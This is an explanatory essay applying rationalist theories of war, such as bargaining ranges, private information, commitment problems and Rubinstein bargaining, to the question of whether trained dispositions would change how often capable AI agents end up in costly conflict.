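# Whether conflict between rational advanced AI agents would depend on trained bargaining dispositions

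## The puzzle of costly conflict between rational agents

AI agents are programs that pursue a goal through many steps on behalf of a person or organisation. Developers can train them to bargain in different ways, such as conceding readily, holding out, insisting on equal shares, or retaliating after a refusal. Researchers disagree about whether such training would still affect the chance that two highly capable agents end up in a conflict that leaves both worse off.

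In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni uses "bargaining" for any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, including lawsuits and diplomacy. AIs might one day bargain over shares of computing power, or over the document that sets out how a jointly trained successor should behave. They have already bargained on a smaller scale in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where Claude models bought and sold goods for the company's employees, with an AI agent on each side of every deal. The market ran for a week in December 2025 with 69 participants, and the stronger models got better prices, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*.

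When a negotiation in that market failed, the only result was that no trade took place. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes two settings where failure would do more harm. In one, agents hack rivals' systems to extort them, and in the other, models recommend actions to military commanders.

### Why fighting is a puzzle

Most of the theory comes from the study of war between states. Wars are ruinous, yet they recur. This could be because leaders are irrational, or because they collect the gains while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) set both explanations aside and asked why leaders who correctly weigh all the losses would still fight.

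A war ends in some settlement, which the two sides could have adopted without fighting. Both would then have kept whatever the war destroyed. This holds even if the fighting destroys little, and even if the winner gains more than it loses. So the fact that one or both sides expected to profit from a war doesn't explain why it happened. The inefficiency puzzle of war is why the two sides failed to find a deal that both preferred to fighting.

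Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* applies the puzzle to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. "Costly conflict" means an outcome that is worse for every party than some other outcome they could have reached. "War" and "fighting" here mean whatever the parties do to each other when talks fail, which for AI agents could be sabotage or a cyberattack as easily as a battle.

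### The bargaining range

Suppose two agents, A and B, contest a block of computing power that is worth 1 to whoever holds all of it. If they fight, A wins the whole block with probability p = 0.5, and otherwise B wins it. Each agent loses 0.1 by fighting, whether it wins or not, so each has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.4. Their combined expected value is 0.8, which is less than the block's value of 1 because the fight destroys 0.2.

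Let x be the share that A receives in a peaceful division, so that B receives 1 − x. A prefers the division to a fight if x is more than 0.4. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 0.4, meaning x is less than 0.6. Any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is therefore better for both than fighting.

In general, let c_A and c_B be the two sides' costs. A's value for war is p − c_A, and B's is 1 − p − c_B. A accepts any x above p − c_A. B accepts any x for which 1 − x exceeds 1 − p − c_B, which means any x below p + c_B. The bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting, therefore runs from p − c_A to p + c_B.

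The width of the bargaining range is c_A + c_B, the total cost of fighting, so the range cannot be empty if fighting costs anything. The parties' relative strength shifts the range without changing its width. If A's chance of winning were 0.8 and each side's cost were 0.1, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9. A would get far more than B, but B would still do better to accept a division within that range than to fight. Fearon notes that the costs are relative to the value of the prize, so two parties who care little about the prize have a wide range even if a fight would do little damage.

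This argument depends on three assumptions. There must be one true probability that A wins, even if the two sides estimate it differently. The stake must be divisible, or the parties must be able to make side payments. And neither side can be too risk-seeking. For example, if both agents value a share x at x squared, half the block is worth only a quarter of the whole to them. A fight is still worth 0.4 to each, but each now needs a share of about 0.63 for peace to be worth as much. Those shares add up to more than 1, so no peaceful division satisfies both. If both sides instead dislike risk, they prefer some peaceful divisions to fighting even when fighting is free.

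Clifton classes both appetite for risk and spite as conflict-prone preferences, meaning preferences that shrink the set of outcomes an agent prefers to fighting. A spiteful agent counts its rival's losses as partial compensation for its own, so fighting is less bad for it and the least it will accept in a settlement rises.

If rational parties fight even when the assumptions hold, something must have kept them from reaching a deal inside the range. Fearon attributes such wars to private information, deals that one side would later have reason to break, and stakes that cannot be divided, though he finds the last explanation less convincing.

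### What "rational" means, and what it leaves open

In this literature, a rational agent is one that maximises expected utility, and it need not be kind or reasonable. It assigns each possible outcome a number for how much it values that outcome, weights these numbers by how likely it thinks each action is to lead to each outcome, and takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose again that A is choosing what to demand. It is sure that B would accept an even split, but it could ask for 0.58, which leaves B 0.42, slightly more than B would expect from a fight. A does not know B's bargaining disposition. B may accept anything that beats fighting, or its developer may have trained it to refuse less than half on principle. If A gives the accommodating kind of B a probability of q, the high demand is worth 0.58q + 0.4(1 − q) to A, where 0.4 is A's expected payoff from a fight. That exceeds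 0.5 when q is above five ninths, or about 56 per cent. An agent that puts q at 0.7 therefore demands 0.58, while an equally rational agent that puts q at 0.4 asks for half. They differ only in their priors, the probabilities that each assigns before it has evidence about this counterpart.

If the gamble goes wrong, A and B each end up with an expected 0.4 when they could have had half, and A will wish it had asked for less. That regret does not make the demand irrational. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* distinguishes what is optimal *ex post*, once the facts are known, from what is optimal *ex ante*, given an agent's uncertainty when it chooses. Every fight inside a bargaining range is a mistake *ex post*, but it may not have been one *ex ante*.

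The same case shows that rational agents can be out of equilibrium, and much of the later argument relies on this distinction. A strategy is a best response if no other strategy would do better for the agent, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others' actual strategies. Suppose A and B name their shares at the same moment and fight if the shares add up to more than 1. If A names 0.55 and B names 0.45, neither could gain by changing its demand alone, so the pair is one of many equilibria. When A asks for 0.58 and B refuses less than half, A's demand is a best response given its beliefs about B, but not given B's actual strategy. Both agents may be maximising expected utility even though they are out of equilibrium. Clifton states explicitly that rationality alone does not guarantee equilibrium.

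An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Every peaceful division that leaves no computing power unused is efficient, and A and B rank these divisions in opposite orders. Theorists call it a bargaining problem when there are several efficient outcomes and the parties' preferences over them conflict.

The bargaining range shows that peace is possible between 0.4 and 0.6, but not where in that range the parties will settle. The choice matters to them because A's best and worst peaceful outcomes differ by 0.2, twice what A would lose in the fighting itself. If each side commits to a demand of 0.55, both demands are modest and within the range, but they total 1.1, so the agents fight.

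Something has to fill the gap, and training is one candidate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* distinguishes an agent's capabilities, what it can do, from its propensities, what it tends to do. An agent may be able to deceive but seldom do it. In a call for research proposals, the foundation gives vengefulness, spite and attachment to a particular idea of fairness as examples of propensities, and notes that people also call these dispositions. A bargaining disposition, then, is a lasting tendency, produced by training, in what an agent demands, concedes, punishes or believes about its counterparts. The B that refuses less than half has one, as does an A that expects most counterparts to give way.

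### Whether they would fight, and whether training would matter

Whether rational agents would fight at all is a separate question from whether the answer depends on how their developers trained them. Any combination of answers is possible.

The essay *value handshakes* gives an example of peace that does not depend on temperament. Two superintelligences, AIs far beyond human ability, might both foresee who would win a war and how, which would make the war redundant. In an example from Clifton, war does break out, because one country expects another to become much stronger and attacks while it can. In a research agenda on conflict between AIs, the Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either can see that the other has done the same. The table adapts these cases to A and B and adds a fourth.

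| Do the agents fight? | Would other training change that? | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Both foresee the result and the cost of a war and settle within the range, whatever their temperaments. |
| No | Yes | Both developers taught their agents to split equally, and the agents settle at 0.5. Had one taught its agent to insist on 0.58, they would have fought. |
| Yes | No | B will soon be far stronger and has no way to bind itself not to exploit that. A attacks now, as a milder agent with the same stake would. |
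| Yes | Yes | Each locks in a demand for 60 per cent. Had training left either one content with 40, there would have been no fight. |

Evidence that capable agents would sometimes fight therefore doesn't show that developers can do anything about it through training, since the fight may be of the kind in the third row. A long record of peace doesn't show that temperament is irrelevant either, because the peace may rest on a norm that every developer happened to instil, as in the second row.

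In practice, both answers are matters of degree. Training might reduce the chance of a fight from 6 per cent to 2 per cent without eliminating it. It might also change who gets what without changing the chance of a fight. For example, a pliant A might settle for 0.45 when a stubborn A would get 0.55, with no war in either case.

### The two positions

On one view, trained bargaining dispositions would make little difference among highly capable agents. Such an agent works out what its counterpart will do and responds as well as it can. If a disposition makes it concede too much, or fight when it should settle, it does worse, and the agent, its developer or competition will correct the error. Agents would then play close to equilibrium however they were trained. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) provides some evidence for this view. It had language models bargain over supply contracts, compared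 them with an ideally rational negotiator, and found that capability governed how much of the available gain they realised and how reliably they avoided contracts that harmed their own side. However, this result is about trade, where the alternative to a deal is no deal. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives another reason to doubt the role of dispositions. It argues that the propensities of current models come mostly from training for helpful and harmless behaviour, and probably reveal little about later agents with other purposes.

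The rival view is that highly capable agents can still differ in their bargaining dispositions, because rationality does not determine which efficient outcome an agent should insist on or what it should expect of an unfamiliar agent. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* argues that even arbitrarily capable agents might have different priors and so make incompatible demands. Preferences matter too, since an agent can maximise expected utility with whatever preferences its training gave it, including spiteful ones. This view is compatible with expecting conflict to be rare. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* predicts that smart agents will mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, and objects only to arguments that this is nearly certain.

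This disagreement matters in practice to developers. If trained dispositions do not end up affecting whether rational agents fight, training an agent to be conciliatory is wasted effort, and the money would be better spent on ways for agents to verify each other's strength or bind themselves to agreements. If dispositions do have an effect, choices about training data that look minor now could decide whether a later dispute ends in a settlement. Hammond and colleagues think it may be feasible to reduce vengefulness, or the habit of seeing every dispute as zero-sum, by changing the human-generated data that agents learn from. The Cooperative AI Foundation already funds work on training schemes that select for cooperative dispositions.

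Conciliation also disadvantages whoever adopts it alone. An agent that settles for 0.42 brings its owner 0.08 less than an even split would, and owners will notice. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) treats the agreeableness that models pick up in their initial training as a poor fit for strategic negotiation, and describes a method for training better negotiators. So developers have reasons unrelated to preventing conflict to change how their agents bargain, and some of those reasons favour a harder bargainer.

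## Why capable agents might all play close to equilibrium

The argument that trained dispositions stop mattering among highly capable agents has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Capability brings agents close to a Nash equilibrium.
2. The equilibrium fixes what each agent does.
3. So once an agent is capable enough, training it to be stubborn or conciliatory makes no difference to how it bargains.

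Few people have set this argument out at length. It appears mostly in blog posts and forum comments, often as an aside that a superintelligence won't need humans to teach it how to bargain. In *Rational Rationality*, Panchekha sums up the thinking behind the premise about capability with the slogan "it's rational to be rational". Rational play benefits an agent whatever others do, so every agent has a reason to move towards it.

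*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post, makes a similarly confident claim about artificial superintelligence (ASI). In a commitment race, each agent hurries to bind itself to a demand before it learns what the other has done. The post argues that agents that are impossible to negotiate with are either stupid or the tools of more intelligent beings, in which case the real negotiation is with their makers. It is about deals between agents that cannot communicate and can only reason about each other. If the point carries over to ordinary bargaining, a developer gains nothing by building a stubborn agent.

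### How losses could correct an agent

In the earlier example, a fight is worth 0.4 to both A and B. If A insists on 0.55 while nearly all its counterparts refuse to take less than half, A keeps fighting and getting 0.4 when it could have had 0.5. Its owner may lose business to firms with better agents. Its developer may see the losses in the logs and retrain it. Or A may recognize that 0.5 is more than 0.4 and drop the demand itself.

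The same pressures act on an agent that concedes too much, but only if it could have got more. If A takes 0.42 because B really would fight rather than accept less than 0.58, A is already playing its best response and has no mistake to correct.

These pressures are also weak when the mistake rarely lowers an agent's payoff. Suppose A always asks for half. Ninety-nine counterparts in a hundred agree, and the other one refuses to take less than 0.55. A fights that one and gets 0.4, when it could have recognised it and settled for 0.45. The loss averages 0.0005 per dispute, or about a tenth of a per cent of what A earns, which an owner would hardly notice. A is very close to equilibrium as measured by its payoff, but it still fights in one dispute in a hundred, and each fight destroys a fifth of the block's value.

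The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* points out a further limit of retraining. Failed deals lower an agent's reward during training, so the agent learns to reach deals with the counterparts it meets there. It may not be compatible with a counterpart that another company developed separately.

Competition can even favour agents that are quick to fight. Panchekha concedes that an agent may have good reasons not to be known as rational. If B can see that A will fight over anything less than 0.55, B does best to give A 0.55. Economists have used this logic to explain how evolution could favour a taste for revenge, if others can observe it.

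*Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* separates this kind of learning and selection among limited agents from a "high rationality road", on which ideal agents reason about each other's beliefs. In *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, Mohlin (2009) studied selection among players who reason about others in different ways. The simplest players ignore what others might be thinking, the next type responds to the simplest, and so on. There is considerable evidence that people in unfamiliar games behave more like these types than like equilibrium players. When Mohlin let the types compete, evolution did not in general lead to Nash behaviour.

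### Learning from past play

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives the best-known mathematical support for the premise about capability. In its model, the same players repeat a game infinitely many times. Each player knows its own payoffs and starts with beliefs about the others' strategies. It updates those beliefs by the rules of probability as it watches the others play, and it maximises its expected payoff. If the players' beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others actually follow, they eventually predict future play accurately, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

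Players meet the condition if their beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives the others' actual strategies some probability above zero, however small. An agent can then start out badly wrong and recover. Suppose A thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that B is the principled kind, which always refuses offers below half. Otherwise, A thinks B is the accommodating kind, which accepts a demand of 0.58 except when it refuses by mistake, one time in ten. A demands 0.58 and B refuses. Since the principled kind is ten times as likely to refuse, A raises its probability for that kind to about 9 per cent. After a second refusal the probability is about 50 per cent, and A does better to ask for half. If A had started at zero, it would have put every refusal down to error, however many fights followed.

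Miller and Sanchirico (1996) gave another proof of convergence, which shows how heavily the result depends on the requirement that players agree from the start on which courses of play are possible. They took this dependence as a reason to doubt the result's relevance.

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) describes games in which rational players never learn to predict each other. Foster and Young begin with matching pennies, in which two players each turn a coin heads or tails up. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If the prize is always a dollar, the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds. Foster and Young then replace the dollar with an ice cream, a milkshake, a Coke or a bag of chips, depending on which sides the coins show, so neither player knows how much the other values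 each outcome.

If one player confidently expects heads, it picks its best reply to heads. An opponent that predicts well would foresee that reply and switch to tails. For both to predict well, at least one must be choosing at random. But a rational player does that only if its two options are worth exactly the same to it, and the probability of such a tie is zero. So in almost every round, at least one player is badly wrong about the other's next move. Foster and Young prove that this holds regardless of the players' priors, how they learn or how far ahead they look.

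The theorem rules out a general guarantee that rational agents will learn about each other. But dividing a block of computing power is a different sort of game, because it has equilibria in which nobody needs to randomise, so the theorem doesn't show that bargainers would fail to learn about each other there.

Even where Kalai and Lehrer's result applies, it does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. If B had been the accommodating kind, A would have learned that 0.58 works, and the two would have settled there. In both cases the players end up predicting each other accurately, but the division depends on B's disposition.

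DiGiovanni, in *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), objects that an agent has to predict its counterpart's behaviour in the current dispute, and that past behaviour may be a poor guide. The counterpart based its earlier choices on beliefs about others that it has since revised. The earlier disputes may also have involved much lower stakes or taken place under stronger law and order. For example, suppose A has watched B split the difference in a thousand small disputes, and the two now contest most of the world's computing power. B's record is consistent with it continuing to split the difference, but also with it having done so only because little was at stake.

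This objection is weak in a market where agents make the same kind of deal thousands of times a day. It is much stronger for rare and very large disputes, which could do the most harm. Without precedents to rely on, the agents could try inspecting each other's plans. But DiGiovanni argues that an agent may prefer not to look before it commits, because a counterpart that knows it looked has a reason to demand more.

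### Reasoning without a track record

Agents without a useful record would have to reason their way to equilibrium, which rationality alone does not guarantee. The economists Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, worked out which strategies players might choose if they are rational and take each other to be rational. These strategies are called "rationalizable", and a combination of them, one for each player, need not be an equilibrium.

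A and B can make clashing demands for 0.55 even if neither makes a logical error and each believes the other is rational. A demands 0.55 because it expects B to ask for 0.45, which would be sensible if B expected A to demand 0.55. B may reason the same way about A and also demand 0.55.

In a passage DiGiovanni quotes, Pearce considers the idea that a player can work out its opponent's choice by imagining itself in the opponent's position. This works only if the opponent has a single rational choice, which Pearce says theorists had simply assumed. Pearce was particularly interested in situations without precedent, such as a nuclear war between superpowers.

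Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, showed what knowledge is enough for players to be in equilibrium. If each player is rational and knows what the others will do, they are in equilibrium by definition. If two players are unsure of each other's choices, each has a conjecture, which is a set of probabilities for what the other will do. Their conjectures form an equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that the other is rational, and know the other's conjecture.

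With three or more players, the requirements are stricter. The players must have a common prior, so that they disagree only because they have seen different evidence. Their conjectures must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Aumann and Brandenburger give examples in which the result fails when one condition is missing, but they note that the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by accident.

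More capable agents would presumably be better at working out each other's payoffs, but knowing what a counterpart expects of them is harder. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, though they don't want to make too much of it. AI agents could be in a similar position if a few widely used models had well-documented bargaining habits. But such agents would reach equilibrium because they knew each other's dispositions, and different dispositions could lead them to a different equilibrium.

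### Zero-sum games and poker

Suppose that the agents do reach an equilibrium. Whether this fixes their behaviour depends on the game.

The argument is strongest for two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In his minimax theorem of 1928, John von Neumann proved that every finite game of this kind has a value, v. One player has a strategy that earns at least v on average whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has a strategy that limits that player to at most v on average.

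Matching pennies for a dollar is a simple example. If the player that wants a match chooses heads with probability p, it wins an average of 2p − 1 dollars a round against an opponent that always plays heads, and 1 − 2p against one that always plays tails. Unless p is one half, one of these averages is negative. At one half both are zero, so even a perfect opponent cannot make the player lose on average. A player disposed to choose heads 60 per cent of the time loses an average of 20 cents a round to an opponent that always plays tails.

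If a two-player zero-sum game has several equilibria, they all have the same value. If the players choose their strategies from different equilibria, those strategies still form an equilibrium, so the players don't need to coordinate on which one to play.

Researchers built strong poker programs on this guarantee. In 2015 a team at the University of Alberta announced that its program Cepheus had essentially solved two-player limit Texas hold'em. Its play was so close to an equilibrium that a person could not tell the difference in a lifetime of play. In 2017 Carnegie Mellon University's Libratus beat four leading professionals at the two-player no-limit game over 120,000 hands. Libratus bluffed because equilibrium play in poker includes some bluffing, not because anyone had trained it to be bold. Two laboratories that separately solved the same two-player game could expect to break even against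 each other over time, whatever styles of play their staff admired.

However, costly conflict is impossible in a zero-sum game, because no outcome can be worse than another for both sides. A and B's game is not zero-sum, since their fight destroys 0.2, and an equilibrium strategy does not protect either of them against a counterpart that plays something else. Demanding half is part of an equilibrium, but an agent that demands half gets only 0.4 if its counterpart demands 0.55. Neither agent can guarantee itself more than 0.4, which is its expected payoff from the fight.

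### Rubinstein's alternating offers

In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model, both sides gain from a deal, but only one division of the gain is credible. *Binding Agreements I* (Ray 2006) gives a short derivation. Two players divide a cake of size 1. Player 1 proposes a division, which player 2 accepts or refuses. After a refusal, player 2 makes the next proposal, and they alternate until someone accepts. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a player's share by a discount factor between 0 and 1, d1 for player 1 and d2 for player 2. If they never agree, both get nothing.

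Any division can be the outcome of a Nash equilibrium in this game. Suppose player 1 always proposes to keep 0.7 and refuses anything less, while player 2 always offers player 1 that much and refuses less than 0.3. Neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. But player 1's threat to refuse is not credible. With a discount factor of 0.9, getting 0.7 in the next round is worth only 0.63 now, so player 1 should accept an offer of 0.65. To exclude such threats, game theorists look for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies are best responses at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach.

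Let x be the share that player 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the share that player 2 keeps when it proposes. Player 1 offers just enough that player 2 gains nothing by waiting, so 1 − x = d2·y. By the same reasoning, 1 − y = d1·x. Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = 1 − d2·(1 − d1·x), and solving for x gives

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2).

If both discount factors are 0.9, player 1 gets 0.1/0.19, or about 0.526, and player 2 gets about 0.474. Player 1's advantage comes from moving first, and it shrinks towards zero as the players become more patient. Ray shows that no other split is possible by applying the same reasoning to the largest and smallest shares a player could get in any subgame perfect equilibrium and finding that they are equal.

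The players agree in the first round and waste nothing. A rational player 1 would like to be thought stubborn, but it would give way if player 2 called its bluff. This model is the most favourable to the view that temperament is irrelevant to bargaining.

Training could still affect the split, because patience is a preference. If player 2's discount factor were 0.8 and player 1's stayed at 0.9, player 1's share would rise from 0.526 to about 0.714. A developer who made an agent impatient would leave its owner with much less of the cake, but there would still be no conflict.

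The model also assumes that neither player can bind itself. Subgame perfection excludes threats that a player would not carry out, but an agent trained to refuse any offer of less than half may carry out that threat even when it would do better to accept.

The single solution also depends on there being only two players. Ray describes an arrangement of punishments that supports many different divisions among n players, some of them wasteful, when their common discount factor is above 1/(n − 1), which is one half for three players. Two players can also have several equilibria if they play a game while they disagree, such as a series of sabotage attempts. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* shows that fully informed and rational players may then delay agreement even though the delay hurts both, although some such games have only one equilibrium, in which the players agree at once.

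### What training could still decide

The conclusion that training makes no difference needs both premises, and each holds only in some settings. Even where both hold, the equilibrium depends on what the players want. The rules of poker set the payoffs in chips, but training can influence what an AI agent values. A spiteful agent and an indifferent one may both play equilibrium strategies and still act differently, because their payoffs differ. Agents can also do equally well while behaving differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), people and language models made similar total gains in their own groups but used different trading strategies.

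Training may also shape an agent's initial beliefs. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that these could depend on a neural network's random initial weights, or on which other agents it happened to train against. One agent might then consider its own threat credible while the other thought it was a bluff. In the essay's example, even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev would have had no guarantee of getting through the Cuban missile crisis safely.

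DiGiovanni criticizes the argument from equilibrium but does not think clashing demands are inevitable, and expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict. The reason, which does not require equilibrium, is that aggressive demands are generally riskier than fair ones because fewer agents will accept them. How much riskier depends on what the other agents will accept, which their developers have some influence over.

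## Conflict in equilibrium: private information, commitment and indivisible stakes

Even if capable agents always played an equilibrium, they might still fight, because some disputes have no reliably peaceful equilibrium. Private information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes, Fearon's three causes of war, can each lead agents to fight even when neither is mistaken about the other's strategy. AI agents may be able to remove some of these causes in ways that states can't, such as by letting others inspect their code. Where these causes remain, the chance of a fight depends on training in some cases and hardly at all in others.

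### A gamble on the other side's costs

Private information means facts about an agent's strength or willingness to fight that others cannot verify. Suppose again that A and B contest a block of computing power worth 1, that each would win a fight with probability 0.5, and that fighting would do A damage worth 0.1. This time A doesn't know how much damage fighting would do to B. The damage is 0.05 if B has good backups and 0.3 if it doesn't. A names a share for itself, and B either accepts or fights.

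A low-cost B expects 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 from a fight, so it accepts any demand up to 0.55. A high-cost B expects only 0.2, so it accepts any demand up to 0.8. A's sensible options are therefore to demand 0.55, which both kinds of B accept, or 0.8, which only the high-cost B accepts. A demand between these would still lead the low-cost B to fight, and would gain A less from the high-cost B.

Let q be the probability that B has the high cost. The safe demand is worth 0.55 to A. The risky demand is worth 0.8q + 0.4(1 − q), since A expects 0.4 from a fight. This is more than 0.55 when q is above 0.375. At even odds the risky demand is worth 0.6, so A makes it, and half the time it fights a low-cost B. In those cases, A and B would both have preferred any division that gave A between 0.4 and 0.55. They fight even though neither has made an error and B is not being stubborn.

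Now suppose A's developer trains it to give more weight to the damage from fighting, so that it counts its own cost of fighting as 0.3. A fight is then worth only 0.2 to A, and the risky demand is worth 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q). This exceeds 0.55 only when q is above about 0.583. At even odds the risky demand is worth 0.5, so A asks for 0.55 and there is no fight. The odds of winning, B's possible costs and A's beliefs about them have not changed.

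In Fearon's general version, B's cost can lie anywhere in a range. If A thinks every cost between 0 and 0.3 is equally likely, and its own cost is 0.1, its best demand carries a one-in-three risk of war. The risk falls to one in six when A's cost is 0.2, and to zero when it is 0.3. Fearon proves that under broad conditions the risk is above zero whenever A's cost is small enough.

Beliefs also matter, because training could leave A's estimate of q above or below the threshold. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that private information and the other causes are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines which disputes end in war. In the example, A makes the same demand whichever B it meets. An effect of training would therefore appear in how often agents fight across many disputes, and would be hard to detect in any one of them.

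An agent that is more averse to fighting can also get worse terms. If B makes the demand and knows A's cost of fighting, B will leave A 0.4 when that cost is 0.1, but only 0.2 when it is 0.3. Training that raises A's cost from 0.1 to 0.3 therefore makes A a safer bargainer when A makes the demand, but halves what A's owner receives when B makes it.

### Why asking does not help

If A asked B what a fight would cost it, and lowered its demand whenever B claimed a low cost, a high-cost B would make the same claim and A would learn nothing. Fearon proves that, unless A chooses its demand at random, a message that costs B nothing to send changes neither the demand nor the risk of war. In July 1914, for example, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, because German leaders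 knew that Russia had a reason to give it whether or not it was true.

A claim is more convincing if making it would be too risky for a bluffer. States mobilise troops or stake their reputations in public, and these signals are informative because they create a risk of war that a less determined state would avoid. They therefore don't eliminate the risk of war, and Fearon notes that they may even increase it. A state may also fight one opponent to convince others that it is willing to fight, and an AI agent with many counterparts could have the same motive.

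### Proof in place of claims

AI agents might be able to prove private information that states can only assert. Clifton suggests that an advanced AI could copy itself and let its counterpart examine the copy. Sometimes all private information is revealed simply because it can be proven, which economists call unraveling.

Suppose A offers B slightly more than A thinks B would get from a fight. If B has the lowest possible cost of fighting, it gains by proving this, because A will then offer it more. If B stays silent, A therefore expects its cost to be higher and offers it less. That gives B a reason to prove its cost if it is the next-lowest, and so on, until B stays silent only if its cost is the highest. A then knows B's cost whether or not B proves it, and has no reason to gamble on an offer that B might reject.

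In the example, however, A leaves B nothing beyond what B would get from fighting. A low-cost B gets 0.45 if it proves its cost and accepts A's demand for 0.55, and also 0.45 if it stays silent and fights. It therefore has no reason to offer proof, and it won't if doing so takes any resources or carries any risk. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses disclosure when the side that learns the truth would use it to push the other down to its walk-away payoff. The effects are hard to predict, and in some equilibria the informed side does worse than it would with no evidence to show.

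A could solve this by promising in advance to demand only 0.53 from any B that proves it has a low cost. That B would get 0.47, and A would get 0.53 instead of the 0.4 it would get from a fight. If B is as likely as not to have a low cost, A's expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.665, because A can still demand 0.8 from a B that offers no proof. But once A has seen the proof, it would do better to demand 0.55, so B will disclose its cost only if A can first bind itself to the promise.

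### Disclosure with conditions attached

A side that proves its strength can also make itself easier to defeat. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence about Russia's forces and a plan based on it. Fearon points out that explaining the plan might have persuaded the Russians to compromise, but would also have made the plan less likely to work.

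*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) models this problem with two countries. The second country has an army that may be strong or weak, and a vulnerable site in one of two places. The first country won't risk a sneak attack without knowing where the site is, but inspectors sent to assess the army would also find the site. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes an offer that only a weak country would accept. A strong country then fights, because admitting inspectors would leave it worse off than war.

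If the second country could reveal its strength and nothing else, a strong one would do so, and the first country could infer weakness from silence. AI agents may find it difficult to reveal one fact about themselves without revealing others. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that an agent may have to share its source code or all the parameters of a neural network to prove anything, which could expose information that a rival can exploit.

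DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure, in which the second country reveals everything only if the first has already bound itself to a particular division of the territory and to leaving the vulnerable site alone. They prove that if agents have devices that can make both commitments and disclosures conditional in this way, every efficient outcome can occur in equilibrium, as long as it gives each agent at least what it could expect to secure if the others punished it for refusing. Peace is then always possible, though the agents still have to settle on the same equilibrium.

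If A will disclose only after checking that B will, and B only after checking that A will, their programs could simulate each other forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, a later version of the paper, describe a program that avoids this because, with a small probability, it discloses and cooperates unconditionally. The simulations eventually reach a round in which this happens, and stop. But a cheat can occasionally exploit the program. To protect secrets, they also suggest that the agents place copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies inspect each other and report only what both agents agreed to release. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

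If disclosure of this kind worked perfectly, A in the example would know which B it faced and make a demand that B accepted, whether A weighed its cost of fighting at 0.1 or 0.3. A's disposition affects the risk of war here only because A is uncertain about B.

### When the agents read the same evidence differently

Disclosure might not end every disagreement about who would win. If A and B each put their own chance of victory at 0.65, and fighting takes 0.1 from each of them, each expects 0.55 from a fight. These add up to 1.1, so no division of the block satisfies both.

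Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, holds that fully rational agents with the same information must have the same beliefs. On that view, disagreement between them can only come from private information, and sharing it would restore the bargaining range. If two analysts reach different conclusions from the same facts because the matter is complicated, Fearon counts this as a limit on their rationality.

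This standard is stricter than maximising expected utility, which doesn't constrain an agent's priors. If training gave A and B different priors about, say, how well cyberattacks work against well-defended systems, they could share every file they had and still both expect to win. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein raises this worry about AI systems and humans, because they may analyse data in quite different ways, and recommends designing AIs to analyse information more as people do. The same reasoning would favour some similarity between rival developers' AIs.

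More evidence would eventually make most priors converge, but evidence about a new kind of war is scarce. Goldstein observes that nobody knows how to convert a multiple-choice benchmark score into a chance of victory, and that there are no past wars between AIs and humans to learn from. The first serious conflict between two AI agents would also lack precedents.

### A shift in power

A commitment problem arises when a peaceful deal fails because one side could not be trusted to keep it later. This can happen even when neither side has private information. Suppose A and B contest one block of computing power this year and another next year, each worth 1. If A attacks now, it wins with probability 0.7, and the winner takes both blocks. If A waits, B will grow stronger and A's chance of winning will fall to 0.3. Fighting costs each side 0.1, and both agents know all of this.

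An attack now is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to A. To prevent it, B can give A all of this year's block, which is worth 1. But next year B will set the terms and leave A only what A could get by fighting then, which is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to A, so A attacks.

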